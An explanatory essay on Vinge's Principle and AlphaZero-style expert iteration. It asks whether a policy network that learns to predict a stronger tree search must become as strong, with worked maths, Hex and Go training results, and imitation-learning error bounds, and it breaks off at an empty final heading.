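# Policy networks that predict tree search: does predicting a stronger player require its competence?

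## The claim that predicting a better player makes you as good

Vinge's Principle holds that, in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, and is a term from AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the aims their makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of that field, developed the idea in essays from 2008 onwards and later on Arbital, an online reference for mathematics and alignment. Game-playing programs offer an unusually clean way to examine the principle. In a training method best known from AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, a neural network learns to predict the moves that a slower and stronger search will choose, and becomes a strong player in the process.

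Vinge ran into this difficulty as a fiction writer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with Vinge recalling that he wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. He had once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can say that a character is a genius, but the author still has to think of the genius's ideas. Vinge's Principle applies the same limit to real agents.

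### The Deep Blue example

The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 the year before and lost the second 3.5–2.5, the score given in the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. Deep Blue was the first program to outplay the best human of its day, though later programs, according to Arbital's *Deep Blue*, play much better chess with much less computing power.

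Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that if you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. So if you can't play that well, you can't predict its move in every position. This argument, which we can call the copying argument, depends on being able to make any move you can name. In chess, anyone who can name a legal move can also play it.

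Whoever writes a superhuman chess program therefore gives up the ability to foresee its moves. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain why programmers could not keep that ability by entering a move by hand for every position the program could meet. There are far too many positions, and the programmers could enter only moves they themselves thought good. The program could then never play better than they did, and none of them was a match for Kasparov.

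Two qualifications come with the principle. One is that the domain must be too complex for perfect play. Tic-tac-toe fails this condition. As Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out, even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, since the human can play perfectly too. An opponent of any intelligence whatever has no room to be better. (Which of several equally good squares it picks may still come as a surprise, but an idle one.)

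The other qualification, given in a parenthesis, is that programmers sacrifice their ability to predict the program's moves "without machine aid". With machine aid the task is trivial, because anyone with a copy of Deep Blue can run it and read off the move. A reader commenting on the Arbital page asked whether a person could do the same on paper, working through Deep Blue's computation line by line. In principle a person could, though the reader granted that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. It is unclear from the parenthesis whether this would count as predicting Deep Blue or only as running it very slowly.

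The principle that a more intelligent agent's moves are unpredictable also doesn't imply that any agent with unpredictable moves is more intelligent. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that searches a part of the strategy space that people handle badly. Its choices could surprise them even if it were the less competent player.

### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Someone who cannot predict a player's moves may still be able to predict how the game will end. Deep Blue's programmers did not know how it would answer a particular attack on its king, but they had good reason to expect its moves to lead towards a win, and they were right. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty. As people become more confident in a program's power, they become more confident about the final outcome and less confident about the next move. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares it to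 being driven to the airport by a local friend in a strange city. The passenger does not know which way the car will turn at each junction, but would bet heavily on arriving at the airport.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky's own chess is too weak to tell the two apart, so in any given position he would predict the same move for either player, the one that looks best to him. He says that believing Kasparov is the better player means putting more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won. A belief about strength can therefore be entirely a belief about results, with no difference in the moves predicted. Since predictability is measured by moves and strength by results, any claim that the two go together has to connect different kinds of measurement.

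A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay found the situation less remarkable than he did, because a thermostat set to 20°C has the same property. One can predict the temperature of the room without being able to predict when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. On this view, the airport and the chess game are ordinary cases of a system that adjusts its actions to reach a fixed end. That seems right as far as it goes, but the thermostat's actions are hard to predict because its circumstances are, whereas a spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's move has all the facts about the board and lacks only the computation.

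Yudkowsky's broader interest was in agents that build other agents or rewrite themselves. If the principle holds, a designer must decide whether to approve a more capable successor without knowing exactly what it will do. The designer can reason only in general terms, such as "whatever the successor does, it will do because it expects a good result". In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the chess comparison for a general audience, replacing Deep Blue with the modern program Stockfish.

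### One position and two ways to choose a move

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary needed for the machine case. White has a king on g1, rooks on d1 and d2, and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a queen on a6, a rook on a8, and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn. This is a *position*, which consists of the arrangement of the pieces, whose turn it is, and the few facts that the board does not show, such as whether a king has moved and so lost the right to castle.

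Black is ahead fourteen points to ten by the usual count (nine for a queen, five for a rook), and the pawns are level. One of White's 22 legal moves wins by force. The rook on d2 moves to d8, giving check, and Black's only legal reply is to capture it with the rook from a8. White's other rook recaptures with checkmate, because Black's own pawns block the king's escape.

A *policy* assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, so here it would be 22 numbers that add up to one. A good policy puts nearly all the probability on the rook move to d8, and a useless one spreads it evenly, at about 4.5 per cent a move. Arbital notes that a forecaster who gives each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a probability of 5 per cent is sure to be well calibrated, meaning that the moves rated at 5 per cent are played 5 per cent of the time. Prediction in this weak sense requires only counting the legal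 moves, whereas Vinge's Principle is about predicting the exact move.

A position's *value* is a single number, the result that the player to move can expect. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, the true value for White here is 1. Counting pieces is a crude way to estimate value, and it is misleading in this position.

*Tree search* is a way of correcting such estimates. The program tries a move, then the replies to it, then the replies to those, so the continuations branch like a tree. It estimates the value of the positions where it stops and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. The checkmate is three moves into this tree, so the search finds it and the piece count no longer matters. But trees grow very fast. With thirty legal moves at every turn, there are 27,000 lines of play after three turns and 729 million after six, so a program has to stop somewhere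 and estimate the value of the positions it has reached. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* says that traditional chess engines look many moves ahead and then apply a very naive estimate, whereas people examine far fewer positions but judge them much better. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising continuations one at a time and spends most of its computation on the most likely ones.

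A *neural network* is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in the position as a row of numbers, passes them through layers of arithmetic, and outputs a policy, a value, or both, hence the terms *policy network* and *value network*. During training, the network is given positions for which the desired output is available, and its weights are adjusted slightly each time to bring its output closer to the desired one. After training, one pass through the network takes about the same amount of computation in every position, easy or hard. A trained policy network might well put most of its probability on the rook move to d8 without exploring any continuations, because positions with a boxed-in king and an open file appeared often enough in its training examples. It is impossible to tell from the output alone whether the network does anything like looking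 ahead during the pass.

### Measuring strength

Chess has a standard scale for strength, named after Arpad Elo, the Hungarian-American physics professor who devised it. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give D = 0 and an expected score of one half. For D = 200, the power of ten is 10^(-1/2), or about 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over a hundred games, that could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws; the formula does not distinguish them. For D = 400, the power of ten is 0.1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The stronger player then scores ten points for every one the weaker player scores, and each further 400 rating points multiplies that ratio by ten.

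The formula uses only differences between ratings, so a rating has no meaning outside the pool of players whose games produced it. In April 2018 the American player Tatev Abrahamyan had a rating of 2366 with FIDE, the world chess federation, and 2473 with the United States federation. Between two players in one pool, that 107-point gap would predict a score of about 65 per cent for the higher-rated player, but here both ratings belong to the same person. The problem is greater for programs, since a developer may rate a program against earlier versions of itself and an online chess site may rate it against human players at fast time limits, and nothing in the two figures shows which pool each came from.

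### A quick predictor of a slow player

In AlphaZero-style training, the search evaluates hundreds of positions before choosing a move, while the network makes one evaluation. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choice, and the network improves from effectively random play to strong play.

Policy networks can seem to confirm Vinge's Principle, because they get better at playing as they get better at predicting. A policy network is trained to predict another player's choices, and one that predicts a strong player well enough also plays well when it makes the moves it predicts. By the copying argument, we shouldn't expect a perfect predictor of a strong player to remain a weak player, since it could make the same moves.

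A policy network that predicts tree search can equally look like a counterexample to this claim. When choosing a move, the network does a small fraction of the search's work, yet it often predicts the move that the search will reach. So perhaps predicting a better player does not require whatever made that player better.

The two interpretations differ in how they define the less intelligent party. If the measure is computation per move, the network is the lesser agent throughout. If the measure is playing strength, the network is still the lesser agent, but training keeps improving it, so by the time it predicts well it is no longer as weak as when it began. The network also never fully meets the premise of the copying argument, which requires predicting the exact move in every position, because a policy network outputs probabilities and is sometimes wrong.

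## How a network learns to predict a search

In AlphaZero-style training, the network learns from a search that it also guides. Two groups developed this method independently. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), at University College London, applied it to the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and named it expert iteration. They called the search the expert and the network its apprentice. The apprentice learns to predict the expert's choices, and the improved apprentice then guides the expert's next searches. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), at DeepMind, used the method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* to train AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero developed.

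### One turn of the loop

In AlphaGo Zero, the network takes a position $s$ and returns a policy $\mathbf{p}$ and a value $v$. The policy's probabilities are called priors because they come before any search. The value ranges from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to +1, a certain win, and is 0 for an even position.

Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree of continuations from $s$, one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at $s$ and works its way down the tree. At every position it takes the move $a$ with the highest total $Q(s,a) + U(s,a)$, where

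$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move $a$, and $U(s,a)$ is a bonus for exploring. In the bonus, $P(s,a)$ is the network's prior for the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have taken it, and the sum under the square root counts the simulations that have taken any move $b$ from that position. The programmers choose the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$, which sets the weight of the bonus relative to $Q$. A move with a high prior starts with a large bonus that shrinks as more simulations take the move, while the bonus of a neglected move grows slowly as simulations take other moves. After enough simulations, the choice of move depends mainly on $Q$.

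A simulation ends when it reaches a position not yet in the tree, which the network evaluates once. The search stores the priors for the moves from that position and carries $v$ back up the path, adding one visit to each move and averaging $v$ into its $Q$. It reverses the sign of $v$ at alternate levels because a good result for one player is bad for the other. If the game is over at the new position, the search uses the result under the rules instead of the network's $v$.

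After the last simulation, the visit counts at $s$ become a policy:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

The number $\tau$ is a temperature. At $\tau = 1$, each move's probability is its share of the visits. Lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between these shares, and as $\tau$ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the most visited move.

The program picks its move from $\pi$ and searches again from the new position, playing both sides until the game ends. Every position in the game then supplies a training example, made up of the position $s$, the search's policy $\pi$ and the final result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move at $s$ went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, to reduce the loss

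$$l = (z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log p(a) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's policy and the network's, which is small when the network gives high probability to the moves that the search visited most. This term trains the network to predict the search. The last term grows with the size of the weights and discourages memorisation of the training examples (AlphaGo Zero set $c$ to 0.0001). The search then uses the adjusted network to play new games.

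### A worked update

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them priors of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Without search, it would play A. A search of 800 simulations then visits A 120 times, B 640 times and C 40 times. At a temperature of 1, the search's policy $\pi$ is (0.15, 0.80, 0.05).

The selection rule leads to roughly this split if $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1 and the average values settle at 0.10 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.08 for C. The square root of 800 is about 28.3, so the bonuses at the end are

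- A: 0.50 × 28.3 / 121 = 0.117
- B: 0.30 × 28.3 / 641 = 0.013
- C: 0.20 × 28.3 / 41 = 0.138

Adding the values gives 0.217, 0.213 and 0.218, which are nearly equal. B has little bonus left, so its total comes almost entirely from its value. A and C have similar totals only because the search has visited them so little.

The cross-entropy before training is

$$-(0.15\ln 0.50 + 0.80\ln 0.30 + 0.05\ln 0.20) \approx 1.15$$

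in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Move B accounts for 0.96 of this, because the search gave it 0.80 and the network only 0.30. Each probability comes from a raw score inside the network, and the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to that score is just $p(a) - \pi(a)$. Here the slopes are +0.35 for A, −0.50 for B and +0.15 for C, so training lowers the scores of A and C and raises that of B. After enough steps the network might output (0.25, 0.65, 0.10). The cross-entropy is then about 0.67. It cannot fall below 0.61, the figure for a network that reproduces $\pi$ exactly. The network's first choice has changed from A to B, and it now makes that choice without searching.

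The same example also trains the network's value estimate. If that estimate was 0.10 and the player to move went on to win, the squared error is (1 − 0.10)², or 0.81, and training pushes the estimate up. Each position in a game has its own search policy, but all the positions share one result. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that this scarcity of independent results can slow value learning, and so limit how well the search can later improve the policy.

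Each of AlphaGo Zero's training steps used 2,048 positions rather than one, and most positions from the middle of a game never come up again. The network therefore has to learn a tendency to prefer moves like B in positions like this one, which is why it can predict the search in positions that the search has never examined.

### Why the search plays better than the network

The loop makes progress only if the search's policy is better than the network's. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy improvement operator in the usual way, as a procedure that takes any policy short of the optimum and returns one that does at least as well from every position and better from at least one. The value of a move is the expected result of making it and then following the old policy. If we know these values exactly, any shift of probability that raises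 the average value of the chosen move in some positions and lowers it in none gives a better policy.

If the values in the worked example are exact, the average value is 0.126 under the network's original priors (0.50 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.08), 0.179 under the search's policy, and 0.163 under the trained network's policy. By this measure, the trained network achieves about 70 per cent of the search's gain without searching.

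The search can improve on the network, even though all its evaluations come from the network, because it evaluates positions further ahead. The network may evaluate a position wrongly but still evaluate correctly most of the positions that arise a few moves later, when a threat has been carried out or a piece has been captured. The rook ending described earlier is an extreme case, since after three moves there was nothing left to estimate. The search also uses the rules, which determine exactly which positions can follow and who has won a finished game. At the start of training, when the weights are random and the evaluations worthless, all the information presumably comes from the results of finished games.

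The size of the improvement depends on the number of simulations. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the visit shares approximate the policy $\mathbf{y}$ that maximises

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{y}).$$

The sum is the average value of the chosen move. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $\mathbf{y}$ has moved from the network's priors, and $\lambda_N$ sets the penalty for moving. The penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. With the values of the worked example held fixed, the formula gives about (0.37, 0.50, 0.13) after 50 simulations and (0.16, 0.79, 0.05) after 800. The search stays close to the priors at first, then relies mostly on what it has found as it gets longer. DeepMind's programmers put AlphaZero's selection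 rule together by hand, before its connection to this problem was known.

### When the search is no better

The guarantee assumes exact values, but a search has only estimates. Suppose the search estimates move B's value at 0.20 when the true value is 0. The average value is then 0.066 under the network's original priors and only 0.019 under the search's policy, so a network that learns to predict this search gets worse. *Targeted Search Control* states that AlphaZero's search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough.

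Oren and colleagues propose trusting a move's value less when it is more uncertain, and they treat fewer visits as a sign of more uncertainty. They added this to a recent variant of AlphaZero and trained it on 9×9 Go. Over five training runs, its average rating was 108 Elo points above the unmodified variant's. The gain suggests that errors in the values were still limiting a method that researchers had been refining for years.

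A search with perfect values can still fail if it has too few simulations to look at every move. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample with the same priors of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The first two moves are worth 0 and the third is worth 1. The network's policy has an average value of 0.2, because it plays the winning move a fifth of the time. If a search has two simulations, uses them on the two most probable moves and plays the better one, it scores 0.

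Grill and colleagues give several reasons why visit counts make a poor target for short searches. A move that suddenly turns out to be good needs many more visits before its share reflects this. The shares are also coarse, since five visits can be divided in only a limited number of ways, and the probability of a move with no visits cannot be corrected upwards, however good the move is. They tried replacing the visit shares with the exact solution of the formula above in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns a model of the game instead of receiving the rules. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, this helped a great deal at 5 simulations a move and only slightly at 50. At 5 simulations, most of the gain came from training the network to predict the exact solution.

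Danihelka and colleagues built a search with a proof of improvement, which the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls unusual among variants of Monte Carlo tree search. Their program adds a random number to the logarithm of each move's prior and searches only the moves with the highest totals. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes the move with the highest total an exact random draw from the network's policy. After the search, the program adds to each total a term that rises with the move's value, then plays the move with the highest new total. This move can differ from the original draw only if its value is higher, so if the values are correct, the program does at least as well on average as the network alone.

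On 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn when its training searches had 16 simulations or fewer, while the new version learned reliably with as few as 2. The difference mostly disappeared with large numbers of simulations. On the full 19×19 board, at 400 simulations a move, the new version was at least as strong as MuZero. Improvement is therefore normal for programs with search budgets like AlphaGo Zero's, though this has been shown by experiment and not proved.

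### The Hex experiments

Hex players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect one pair of opposite edges. Anthony and colleagues used a 9×9 board. Their first expert was a Monte Carlo tree search without a network. It ran 10,000 simulations per move and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. The experiment therefore started as ordinary imitation of a fixed planner, so we can see what they gained by later adding the trained network to the search.

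Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict the move the search chose and another to predict the share of visits it gave each move. Each network trained on 100,000 positions, taken from separate games to keep them from being too similar. The networks predicted the search's move about equally well, in roughly half the positions, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger in play. They argue that when two moves have almost the same number of visits, the visit-share loss hardly penalises the network for preferring the wrong one, so training can concentrate on positions where the choice matters.

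Three more batches of 100,000 positions, drawn from the network's own play, added another 120 points. The resulting network won 87 of 162 games (54 per cent) against the search it had learned to imitate. That is about one standard error above an even score, so it is safest to call the two players equal.

The search was then changed to give a bonus to moves the network rated highly. The new search beat the old one in 97 per cent of games, and it was also far stronger than the network alone, which was roughly as strong as the old search. Consulting the network made each search take about twice as long, but the extra time doesn't explain the result, because doubling the old search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56 per cent.

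Anthony and colleagues then compared the full expert iteration loop with REINFORCE, a standard method that uses no search and makes moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. Both methods started from the best imitation network. Over five training runs each, expert iteration produced stronger networks sooner and varied little from run to run. It learned even faster when they kept earlier examples and retrained the network after every 24,300 new moves from the search, instead of waiting for 243,000.

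A longer run first trained the network on about 550,000 positions, then added a value output and generated another 7.4 million examples. The version with the value output clearly outplayed one that continued training for the same time without it. Later networks, playing without search, also comfortably outperformed the searches from earlier in the run.

The final program, with its search, won 75.3 per cent of games against MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 simulations a move, and 59.3 per cent when MoHex ran 100,000. MoHex 1.0 was a former champion program with hand-written theorem-proving code for discarding bad moves. It was the newest version the researchers could obtain, but its successor was about 250 points stronger on an 11×11 board, so they claimed only that their program was competitive with the best.

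### AlphaGo Zero's training

AlphaGo Zero ran the same loop with about 100,000 times as much computation, by Anthony and colleagues' estimate. It started from random weights and used no human games. Apart from the rules, its design included little knowledge of Go beyond the board's grid shape and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change the game.

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. Each move came from a search of 1,600 simulations, which took roughly 0.4 seconds. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted forty days and produced 29 million games. In both, the programs for playing games, adjusting the network and testing it all ran at the same time:

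- The best network so far played batches of 25,000 games against itself, with search. It used a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves, so that the games varied, and then always played the most visited move.
- The training program drew positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and saved a new version of the network every 1,000 steps.
- The testing program played 400 games between the new version and the current best, again with 1,600 simulations a move. The new version took over only if it won more than 55 per cent.

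By the Elo formula, 55 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 35 points. Two equal players would produce such a score by chance in only about one test in forty. The test measured how well the search played with each network, not how accurately the network predicted the search, so a network that predicted better but made the search weaker would have failed. Anthony and colleagues did not run such a test in Hex and found that they did not need one.

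Silver and colleagues mixed random noise into the priors at the root of the tree, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search could still explore moves to which the network had wrongly given low probability. Danihelka and colleagues object that this can break the guarantee of improvement, since noise added to an already optimal policy can only make it worse. AlphaGo Zero still kept improving, and after 72 hours of training it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

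### A planner built from its predictor

A network can also learn from a planner that doesn't use it. For example, one could run Stockfish on millions of chess positions and train a network to predict its moves. This is distillation from a fixed engine. Training the network would not change Stockfish's moves, and the network's progress would consist of matching them more often. Silver and colleagues mention an earlier project of this type by Guo and colleagues, who trained networks on the output of a tree search for Atari games that never used the networks. Anthony and colleagues add that even with 800,000 examples, the trained network fell well short of the search.

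In expert iteration, the search uses the network that is trained to predict it, or a slightly older version of that network. The network supplies the priors that direct the search and the values that the search averages. When the network predicts the search, it is therefore predicting the combined result of its own evaluations of hundreds of later positions. The stronger player is the weaker one plus a procedure that runs it many times. Deep Blue's search, by contrast, doesn't use the judgments of a spectator trying to guess its moves.

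The search also changes as the network learns. A better network gives better priors and values, which usually make the search stronger, and the stronger search supplies new targets. In the worked example, the network had moved most of the way to (0.15, 0.80, 0.05). But the next search of that position starts from priors of (0.25, 0.65, 0.10) and uses retrained values, so it will return something different. The network and the search can therefore both improve greatly while their rate of agreement stays constant. This is consistent with AlphaGo Zero's training on only the latest 500,000 games, because older games record the choices of a weaker search.

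Anthony and colleagues attribute the speed of learning to two factors, how much stronger the search is than the network and how much of that gap the new network closes. Within one round, they treat the search's strength as an upper limit for the network. With a fixed engine, the limit stays the same, and further training adds little once the network reaches it. In the loop, the limit rises whenever a new network makes the search stronger, which is how later Hex networks could outplay searches from earlier in the same run. The policy would stop changing only if the search returned the network's own priors in every position. AlphaGo Zero was still far from that point after forty days, when it rated more than 2,000 Elo points higher with search than its network did alone.

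Most of the benefit of searching may come during training. Hamrick and colleagues (2021) studied MuZero's uses of search separately in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, on tasks that included Atari games, the puzzle Sokoban and 9×9 Go. Search helped most by computing targets for the network and generating the games it learned from, and less by choosing moves after training.

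## What the copying argument proves

The copying argument compares a stronger player with a copier, which may be a person or a program. It has three premises:

1. In every position that comes up in its games, the copier knows exactly which move the stronger player would make.
2. The copier knows this before its time for the move runs out.
3. The copier is free to make that move.

If all three hold, the copier makes every move the stronger player would have made in its place. Against the same opponent, it plays the same games and so gets the same results. The argument is valid, and it doesn't depend on how the copier knows which moves to make. For example, a beginner would satisfy the premises if a grandmaster told them each move.

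### Testing the premises

The first premise requires the copier to be right about every position that actually arises, but not about any others. Because it requires perfect prediction in those positions, the argument is weak in reverse. If someone plays worse than Deep Blue, it follows only that they would mispredict at least one of its moves. A player who loses every game to Deep Blue could still predict 39 of every 40 moves it makes.

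The copier must also have all the information that the stronger player's choice depends on. For a program, this might include the time left on its clock or results kept from its previous search. Even this isn't enough if the player chooses randomly. In the first 30 moves of its training games, AlphaGo Zero drew each move at random in proportion to the search's visits, so no copier could have predicted the exact move with certainty. The argument still works if the copier has the exact probabilities and draws its own moves from them. Its results will then be the same on average, even though its moves often differ.

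In board games, someone who can predict a stronger player's move can easily make that move themselves, but in other activities people often can't perform the action they predict. For example, a spectator may know exactly where a tennis champion will place the next serve and still be unable to hit it there.

### Running Deep Blue on paper

The premise about time matters to an argument that a reader made on Arbital. The reader suggested that a person could work through Deep Blue's program by hand, executing every line more slowly, and concluded that in pure competence the person can do whatever the computer can. On this view, Deep Blue is "better" only if we count speed, and the reader accepted Vinge's Principle for such programs only where there is a time limit.

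With a time limit, the person doesn't satisfy the second premise. A move that required a billion elementary operations would take the person almost 32 years at one operation per second without sleep. If there is no time limit, all three premises hold, and the person plays as well as Deep Blue. The paper simulation is therefore not a counterexample to the copying argument, because it never produces an exact predictor that plays worse than the player it predicts.

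The copying argument does make it harder to describe the predictor as less intelligent, because we have to decide what the predictor is. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room raises the same problem. Searle imagined a person who speaks only English but produces sensible Chinese answers by following written rules for handling Chinese symbols. In an exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, he tells the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that the room can understand Chinese even if the person inside does not. By the same reasoning, the chess player here is the person together with the paper and the program. That system is as strong as Deep Blue but vastly slower. Without the paper, the person cannot predict Deep Blue's next move. It seems most sensible to count the paper as "machine aid", since the person contributes only clerical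 labour.

### Playing from a forecast

Someone who can't name Deep Blue's exact move may still have a well-calibrated forecast of it. A thought experiment on Arbital shows why such a forecast can't replace knowing the exact move. On every turn, you write down a probability for each move that Deep Blue might make. RandomBlue is an imaginary player that picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You would have the same expectations about the next move from either player, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

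You should also draw different conclusions when each player surprises you. Deep Blue makes the move it rates highest, so when it makes a move you thought improbable, it has most likely found something better than the best move you could see, and your prospects have got worse. When RandomBlue makes an improbable move, your prospects have improved, because a random draw has selected a move you had good reason to think poor.

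Good calibration doesn't make RandomBlue a good player, because calibration doesn't measure whether the forecaster can tell good moves from bad ones. A forecaster that gives every legal move the same probability is well calibrated, but a RandomBlue that used its forecasts would choose among legal moves uniformly at random.

A more informative forecast makes a better RandomBlue, but sampling still makes it agree with Deep Blue less often than if it always played the most probable move. Suppose that in every position you give one move a well-calibrated probability of 0.80 and two others 0.10 each. A player who always makes your most probable move will agree with Deep Blue 80 per cent of the time, while RandomBlue will agree only 66 per cent of the time (0.80² + 0.10² + 0.10²), because one in five of its moves will be one to which you gave a probability of only 0.10. A policy network also outputs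 probabilities, so its strength depends partly on whether it plays its most probable move or draws at random.

### Three readings of the principle

Vinge's Principle can be read in several ways when applied to a policy network. The copying argument proves one of them, the *ability reading*, which is that exactly predicting an agent enables the predictor to play at least as well as that agent. If a network named the search's move in every position that came up, it would play as well as the search without searching. The time and freedom premises hold here because one pass through the network is quick and its outputs are legal moves. Under this reading, the network can still be small and use little compute.

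On the *resource reading*, a predictor must use about as much computation per move as the agent it predicts. If this were right, a network that makes one evaluation could never reproduce the choices of a search that makes 1,600. The copying argument doesn't support this reading, because its only premise about computation is that the copier finishes in time. In some domains the resource reading is false. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a coin that starts heads up and turns over once a minute. To predict which side will show after a hundred minutes, you check whether a hundred is even, and this takes the same work however long the coin has been turning. Whether chess and Go allow such shortcuts is a separate question for mathematics and experiment.

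On the *learning reading*, a weaker agent can come to predict a stronger one only by becoming as strong. This follows from the ability reading only when the prediction is exact. A network that predicts the search exactly can play as well as the search, however weak it was when training began. But a network that still makes errors might have become much more accurate while its play hardly improved, if the moves it still got wrong were the ones that decided games. The learning reading also doesn't specify whether the network learns to look ahead within a single pass, or to recognise the kinds of position in which a certain move tends to be good.

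All three readings concern the network. Training it does little to help its engineers predict moves themselves. Without a computer, a programmer at DeepMind could predict AlphaGo Zero's next move no better after training than before. With a computer, the programmer could already run the search, and the trained network adds only a faster, less reliable substitute. A good policy network is therefore not evidence against the principle if the principle is a claim about designers and the systems they build.

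### What a wrong prediction costs

Real networks make mistakes, so the useful question is how much strength each mistake costs. Suppose a copier makes 40 moves in a game, and imagine a series of mixed players. The first makes the copier's first move and then lets the stronger player finish the game. The second makes the copier's first two moves before handing over, and so on up to the fortieth, which is just the copier. Each mixed player differs from the one before it in a single choice. Both reach the same position, one makes the stronger player's move there and the other makes the copier's, and the stronger player finishes both games. The difference between their average results is the value that this choice gives up. Adding the 40 differences gives the copier's total loss:

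$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) = \sum_{t=1}^{40} \mathbb{E}\left[Q^*(s_t, \pi^*(s_t)) - Q^*(s_t, \hat{\pi}(s_t))\right].$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the stronger player, $\hat{\pi}$ is the copier, and $J$ is a player's average result against a fixed opponent. The copier makes its $t$-th move in position $s_t$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the average result of making move $a$ in position $s$ if the stronger player takes over afterwards. This identity is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford introduced in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses the same series of mixed players in one of its proofs.

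When the copier and the stronger player choose different but equally good moves, the difference adds nothing to the sum. If the copier finds a better move than the stronger player's, that term is negative and offsets losses elsewhere. The sum covers the positions that the copier reaches, which may be unlike those in the stronger player's games.

Because of that difference, a copier's accuracy on the expert's own games can be a poor guide to how well it will play. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed how large the gap can be. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a loss of up to 1, and a copier errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations the expert encounters. One early error can lead the copier into situations it never saw in training and spoil every remaining step, so its total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$.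 With 40 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, this is 16 out of a possible 40.

Ross and colleagues describe a sequence-prediction problem, due to Kääriäinen, in which the number of mistakes does grow in this way. A program learns to predict each item from the correct previous item, but must then predict from its own previous answer. For a program with a 1 per cent error rate in training, their formula gives about 6.4 mistakes in 40 steps, compared with 0.4 if the errors were independent. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the quadratic growth as an inability to get back on track after a mistake. It also constructs problems in which no method can avoid this growth, even if the learner may ask the expert what to do.

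In many problems, errors cause less loss than this. If the expert could recover from any single wrong move with an added loss of at most $u$, and the copier's error rate is $\varepsilon$ on the positions it reaches itself, Ross and colleagues show that the total loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$. To get a low error rate on those positions, they propose a procedure called DAgger. The copier plays, the expert labels each position reached with the move it would have made, and the copier trains on these labels together with all the earlier ones. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a near-optimal planner. The Hex researchers gained 120 Elo points in a similar way, by having the search label positions from the network's own play.

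DAgger still treats all disagreements with the expert alike. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) gives the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff, where some departures from the expert's steering matter much more than others.

### Forty moves at one per cent

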